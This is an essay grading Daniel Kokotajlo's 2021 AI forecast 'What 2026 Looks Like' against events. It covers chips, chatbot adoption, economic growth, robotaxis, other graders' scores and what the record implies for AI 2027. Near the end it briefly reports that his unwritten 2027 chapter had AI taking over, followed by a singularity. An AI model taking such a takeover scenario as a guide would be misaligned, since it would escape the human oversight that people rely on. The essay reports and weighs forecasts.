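The chapter describes the battle as under way in 2024 but doesn't say when it started. It was under way that year. In December the United States tightened its controls again, and China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. But nothing in the chapters for 2022 and 2023 hints at the battle, so a reader would conclude that it started about two years later than it did. The battle was also one of the safer predictions in the story, because by August 2021 the United States had already put tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and cut the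 Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists Kokotajlo's forecast that "lots of new fabs" (chip factories) would ease the chip shortage in 2024 among the claims that seemed furthest off. Spicer found seven new fabs opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

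Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how much AI would help to design chips. He had also been too optimistic about fabs. Collier thought he had the direction right, since many fabs were in the works, but nearly all of them were late. The chip shortage had got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

"Shortage" in Kokotajlo's prediction could refer to either of two chip shortages. When he wrote it, carmakers and console makers were short of ordinary chips, and that shortage had largely passed by 2023, earlier than he predicted. The next shortage was mostly about AI: Nvidia's suppliers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of the capacity to package it with processors, and new fabs of the usual kind would have done little about either. A grader who took the prediction to mean the 2021 shortage could grade it more generously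 than Kokotajlo did.

He also predicted a "new chip shortage" for 2026, with heavy investment in fabs that take years to build. That has largely come true. Memory makers shifted production towards AI servers, and the price of ordinary memory rose steeply from late 2025. But the shortage of AI chips wasn't really new, because the earlier one had never eased as expected.

Collier also made the more general criticism that people who expect AI to advance quickly tend to forget that anything physical takes longer. Kokotajlo answered that he used to believe this but now considers it a myth. He said that chip fabs were one of many possible physical predictions, and that he had never said humanoid robots would be everywhere. If anything, he thought he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society, and he cited the number of people who use chatbots, economic growth and self-driving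 cars.

### Users and economic growth

Kokotajlo had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier that the number was "already billions". OpenAI (September 2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported that it had 1.2 billion users a week. PPC Land (October 2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion users a month. Many people use both, so the figures can't be added together, but his prediction was clearly too low. This may be partly because he predicted a lull in 2024, when chatbots would already have captured most of their likely users.

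His example about growth is weaker. He reminded Collier that he had predicted no GDP growth from AI in 2026, and offered this as a sign that he had been too cautious. He had actually written that the new products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet". That was correct, judging by the International Monetary Fund's January 2026 forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 per cent that year, the same as its estimate for 2025 and a little below the average for the two decades before the pandemic.

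He may have been thinking of the United States, where spending on AI has shown up in the national accounts. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for nearly all American economic growth in the first half of 2025. But that investment was mostly spending on building AI, much of it on imported equipment. It doesn't show that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive, which is the acceleration Kokotajlo was writing about.

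### Self-driving cars

In the 2023 chapter, self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". Most people in the story conclude that current methods can't handle the complexity of the real world, but a minority of "true believers" think the same methods would work if the networks were a hundred times bigger or could crash a hundred thousand times during training. Both are too expensive, so the argument is never settled. When Collier pressed him about physical things, Kokotajlo replied, "I also said no self-driving cars."

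This was a fair description of the mood in 2023 but wrong as a forecast. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo, Google's sister company, had been carrying passengers without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix since 2020, before Kokotajlo wrote the scenario. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, and by Waymo's own analysis they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

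The service is still small and has had setbacks. Uber's drivers complete more than 30 million trips a day, so Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips is well under one per cent. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and the company then paused freeway rides across the country. Even so, at half a million passenger trips a week, driverless ride-hailing has plainly started.

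The prediction therefore helps Kokotajlo against Collier's criticism, but not for the reason he gave. He said he had rightly expected little physical change, when he had actually expected too little. He was too optimistic about chip fabs and too pessimistic about cars, and errors in opposite directions are poor evidence that he habitually overestimates how fast the physical world will change.

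## What did other graders find, and how much forecasting skill does the record show?

### Spicer's count

Jonny Spicer seems to be the only person who has scored the scenario claim by claim. He posted *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* on 24 February 2025, so it covers only the chapters for 2022 to 2024. He spent about an hour deciding which predictions had come true, mostly by intuition, with a quick web search when he was unsure.

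Spicer took his scoring scheme from Arb, a research consultancy that had graded the predictions of well-known futurists. Each claim gets a correctness score of 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. It also gets a difficulty rating of 1 if it was already common knowledge, 2 if it was expert consensus, 3 if it was speculation that followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if it was prescient with no trend to go on. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score of up to 10.

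These are his counts, with totals and averages worked out from them:

| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Spicer was surprised that more than half the claims were completely correct, since Kokotajlo had offered the story as just one way things might go. The share fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 50 per cent for 2023 and 44 per cent for 2024, as one would expect of longer-range forecasts.

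Spicer's own totals are slightly different. His bottom row has 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which with the 19 right makes 33, though he prints 35 as the total. He probably found 33 predictions himself and then added two that o3-mini had spotted. Both were about 2022, and the discrepancy disappears if he scored one as partly right and the other as wrong but forgot to update the bottom row. If so, he gave full marks to every claim he had picked out of the 2022 chapter himself. That would be generous, since Kokotajlo had admitted that he expected better public models by then.

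He also reported an average correctness of 1.43. That average requires a total of 50 points over 35 claims, but the scores in his table add up to 47. He had changed several scores after showing a draft to another forecaster, so the average may come from a different version. The gap is too small to affect anything that follows.

For comparison, Spicer noted that Arb had given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov an average correctness of 0.82 and an average smartness of 2.50. Kokotajlo's smartness score was 3.37. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. In the claims Spicer graded, Kokotajlo was predicting about three years ahead at most.

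Kokotajlo's smartness score is lower than the 2 × 2 = 4 that someone would get by making only expert-consensus predictions and getting them all right. By Spicer's ratings, Kokotajlo earned much of his credit on fairly safe claims and lost it on harder ones. Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned credit, weighted by how much they earned. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, between expert consensus and speculation on trend, and about 3 for Asimov. Every claim that Spicer marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

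### Did AI slow down in 2024?

Spicer put two claims about 2024 among the story's three most impressive. One was that nobody would see models substantially bigger than those of 2023, and the other was that the largest training run would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). He put another 2024 claim, that the hype would begin to fade, among the two that seemed furthest off.

The compute figure was very accurate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training compute, estimates that Google used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023. The largest 2024 models for which Epoch gives a figure, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The exact match is partly luck, because Epoch has to infer many of these figures from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of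 2.2 on average.

Spicer first checked the prediction against a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fourteenth of the predicted amount. He had therefore praised the claim on evidence that counted against it, an error that shows how rough grading done in an hour can be. A reader pointed out the mismatch and suggested using Grok-2, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Spicer corrected his spreadsheet.

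Kokotajlo deserves credit for choosing the right trend to extend. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so his forecast implied growth of about 3.6 times a year from 2020. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend from GPT-3 to 2024 would have given a figure about a hundred times too high.

The claim about bigger models is half right. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI estimated that two later models were much smaller, with about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the decrease partly to the surge in demand after GPT-4, since smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users.

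But Collier objected that companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and she was right. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports general agreement that Anthropic trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and then decided not to release it. Elon Musk said in the summer of 2024 that xAI was starting to train Grok-3, according to Towards AI's *TAI #110; Llama 3.1’s scaling laws vs 100k+ H100 clusters?*. xAI released it in February 2025, and Epoch puts its compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times Kokotajlo's figure. If a grader dates training runs by when they happened instead of when the model was released, the compute prediction looks much worse too.

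Kokotajlo also wrote that companies would refine their models "rather than training new or bigger ones". They did plenty of refining, but they also kept training new models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted about two new models a month trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024.

Spicer and one of his readers disagreed completely about the prediction that hype would fade in 2024, which the reader called "completely on the money". Late in the year, Bloomberg and The Information did report some disappointment: Claude 3.5 Opus had performed worse than Anthropic hoped. But Kokotajlo expected hype to fade because chatbots would already have captured most of their users, and ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. Spicer's grade is closer to the truth, although a reader who followed the technical news could reasonably remember 2024 as a lull.

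### Alexander, Ruthenis and Nardo

Scott Alexander gave the most enthusiastic verdict. "He got it all right," he wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025, before adding "not literally all" and listing three errors (chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda). He thought that someone who didn't check the publication date might take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the previous four years. Less than two months earlier, Spicer had counted seven wrong claims and nine doubtful ones. The two verdicts are compatible, because Alexander was judging the story's general shape, which can be right even if many details are wrong. He exaggerated a little when he said that Kokotajlo wrote it two years before ChatGPT existed, since the gap was less than sixteen months.

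In a 2025 comment under *What 2026 looks like*, Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong about AI risk, was impressed that Kokotajlo had predicted the failures of language models as well as their successes. Ruthenis cited the startups whose products didn't quite work, the trouble models had acting on their own or coming up with new ideas, and the dismissal of "scary AI" demonstrations. Ruthenis said they couldn't have come close to predicting any of this in 2021.

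Nardo (2026) had much more of the record available when *Forecasting alpha is running out* was published on 1 December. "Alpha" is an investor's word for doing better than the market. Nardo concludes that the technical forecasts held up and that the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Spicer had formed a similar impression from skimming his results.

The pattern is real but less clear than Nardo suggests. Nardo's four failures are the surge in propaganda, AI persuasion, censorship and the divided internet. In the story, all four are part of powerful groups using AI to control what people believe, so they are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. Nardo counts the revenue forecast and the chatbots' talk about their feelings as successes, although neither is really technical. The list of failures also omits self-driving cars, AI companions that play video games,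 and the use of Diplomacy as a route to agents, all of which are at least partly technical.

### How independent were they?

Alexander, one of *AI 2027*'s five authors, praised the older story in the post that launched the new one. He said he had helped with the writing and publicity but could take no credit for the forecast itself. Even so, he wanted readers to take *AI 2027* seriously, and a good record for its lead author helps with that. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) itself cites "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

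Eli Lifland, the forecaster who saw Spicer's draft, co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. It came out less than six weeks after Spicer's post. Spicer changed several correctness scores after hearing from Lifland but didn't say whether they went up or down. He noted that Lifland had not reviewed every prediction carefully and did not endorse all the scores. The only numerical grading therefore involved one of Kokotajlo's close collaborators, though this doesn't show bias.

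Nardo cites Spicer's evaluation and Kokotajlo's interview with Collier, and quotes Kokotajlo's admissions about propaganda and persuasion, so this verdict is not an independent count. Collier had no part in AI 2027 and disputed several claims, but she went through the scenario with Kokotajlo, who could explain what he had meant.

There is also a selection effect, because people who found the story unremarkable in 2021 had little reason to go back and score it. Spicer, Ruthenis and Nardo all published on LessWrong, where the story first appeared and many readers already admired it. The best protection against these problems is evidence that doesn't depend on a sympathetic reader, such as Epoch's compute estimates, but few of the claims are definite enough to check that way.

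No comparable count seems to exist for the chapters on 2025 and 2026. They include one of Kokotajlo's best predictions, the working assistants, and one of his worst, the divided internet. The share that Spicer marked fully correct, 54 per cent, may therefore not hold for the whole story.

### Compared with whom?

Ruthenis asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or had just paid attention to the right things before other people did. Kokotajlo replied that paying attention to the right things early is how one makes unusually good predictions. He recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him at the time that the story seemed about right.

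If Kokotajlo remembers this correctly, he knew much more than the public about where AI was going, but perhaps not much more than other insiders. Still, agreeing with a scenario is much easier than writing one, and those insiders did not publish dated forecasts of their own, so nobody can tell which of the scenario's mistakes they would have avoided.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, published a rival list of predictions under the scenario in 2021, and several of them are easier to check than Kokotajlo's.

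- **Model size.** Hendrycks expected models with about 10 trillion parameters in 2023, while Kokotajlo expected about half a trillion. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion, Hendrycks was too high by a factor of 5.6 and Kokotajlo too low by a factor of 3.6.
- **Mathematics.** Hendrycks had helped to create the MATH benchmark, but his 40 per cent for 2024 was far too low. Google's Minerva model passed 50 per cent in June 2022. Kokotajlo gave no figure for MATH, but he too underestimated how well models would reason in 2024.
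- **Law.** Hendrycks expected models to pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023, and GPT-4 did so that March. Kokotajlo made no prediction as definite as this about what the models of 2023 could do.
- **Forecasting.** Hendrycks expected AI to be a competitive forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus in 2025. This depends on what "competitive" means. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the site's top human forecasters were still beating individual bots in May 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander was readier to believe that bots had caught up.

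Hendrycks did about as well as Kokotajlo on these four claims, though four are far too few to rank two forecasters. Hendrycks was more willing to give numbers. Kokotajlo's advantage is that he described how the developments would fit together instead of listing separate milestones.

Hendrycks's mistake about mathematics was common. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on the same benchmark, and they expected scores to reach 50 per cent in about 2025. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated it.

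In such a period, anyone who always expects rapid progress will look like a good forecaster. That can't fully explain Kokotajlo's record, because he also predicted a lull for 2024, no acceleration in world economic growth and no self-driving cars. Spicer thought that, if anything, he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

### The chapter nobody has graded

The story stops in 2026, but in his late-2022 review Kokotajlo explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he imagined a singularity following by about 2029. He said he had stopped because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to post the rest first. Alexander later gave another, compatible reason that the sequel never appeared: OpenAI had hired Kokotajlo and limited what he could say in public.

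Kokotajlo wanted the ending on record because he thought many readers had misunderstood the story. People who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had told him that the story seemed about right. He thought they hadn't noticed that the abilities AI would need for a takeover, or for speeding up AI research, were already appearing in the chapters they agreed with.

The assumptions that led Kokotajlo to predict chatbots and assistants also led him to predict an AI takeover in 2027. The published scenario includes only the milder predictions, so its grades leave out the takeover. He deserves credit for disclosing the ending in 2022, when he could have kept quiet about it. But if 2027 passes without a takeover, his original forecast will have been wrong about its most important event, however well the earlier chapters score.

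He hasn't moved far from those dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Ege Erdil, gave it around 20 per cent.

### How far does the record support AI 2027?

When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her believe him about AI 2027, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead than the 2021 scenario did, but it covers much more technological change. Its forecast depends on models that keep learning while they work, completely new architectures and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Kokotajlo had made a similar point to Ruthenis in 2025, when he said that the 2021 scenario forecast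 fairly ordinary progress and its effects on society, and that AI 2027 does the same for about two years before "things go wild".

Collier said that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo accepted that an improbable claim needs more evidence and that each added layer of speculation makes a story less likely, but he objected that people often misjudge what is improbable. He suggested that she imagine how far-fetched the 2021 story would have seemed to her in 2021, and compare that with her reaction to AI 2027. He also pointed out that economists who relied on precedent two hundred years ago would have ruled out the growth that followed. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

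His test helps counter the feeling that AI 2027 sounds too much like science fiction, but it can't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. We would expect popular chatbots in 2023 and working agents in 2025 about equally whether automated research leads quickly to superintelligence or runs into bottlenecks. The record is therefore a good reason to trust Kokotajlo's sense of what AI companies will build next, but a much weaker reason to believe the second half of AI 2027.

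Nardo gives a different reason for caution. Forecasters like Kokotajlo did well by extending trends in technology, but AI's course now depends more on politics, economics and culture, which they have predicted less well. They can't extend a trend to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Nardo cites AI 2027, which predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

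Nardo also argues that the forecasts are becoming less precise, because the 2021 story describes one future while AI 2027 has two endings and its authors are openly uncertain about dates. This argument is less convincing, because a story that describes only one future can still be imprecise, and AI 2027 contains many more numbers that a grader can check.

Its authors have already checked some of them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.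 By July, with more data, they had raised the overall estimate to about 75 per cent. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, a simple average over individual predictions already gave 75 per cent, but they thought averaging by category was better.

At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, two years of the AI 2027 story take about three years and one month, and at 75 per cent, two years and eight months. That delay would not discredit the forecast, because AI 2027 presented 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, with median estimates somewhat later. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was, on the whole, too slow about what AI would be able to do, while AI 2027 has so far been too fast, so readers can't correct his next forecast just by shifting all its dates in the same direction.
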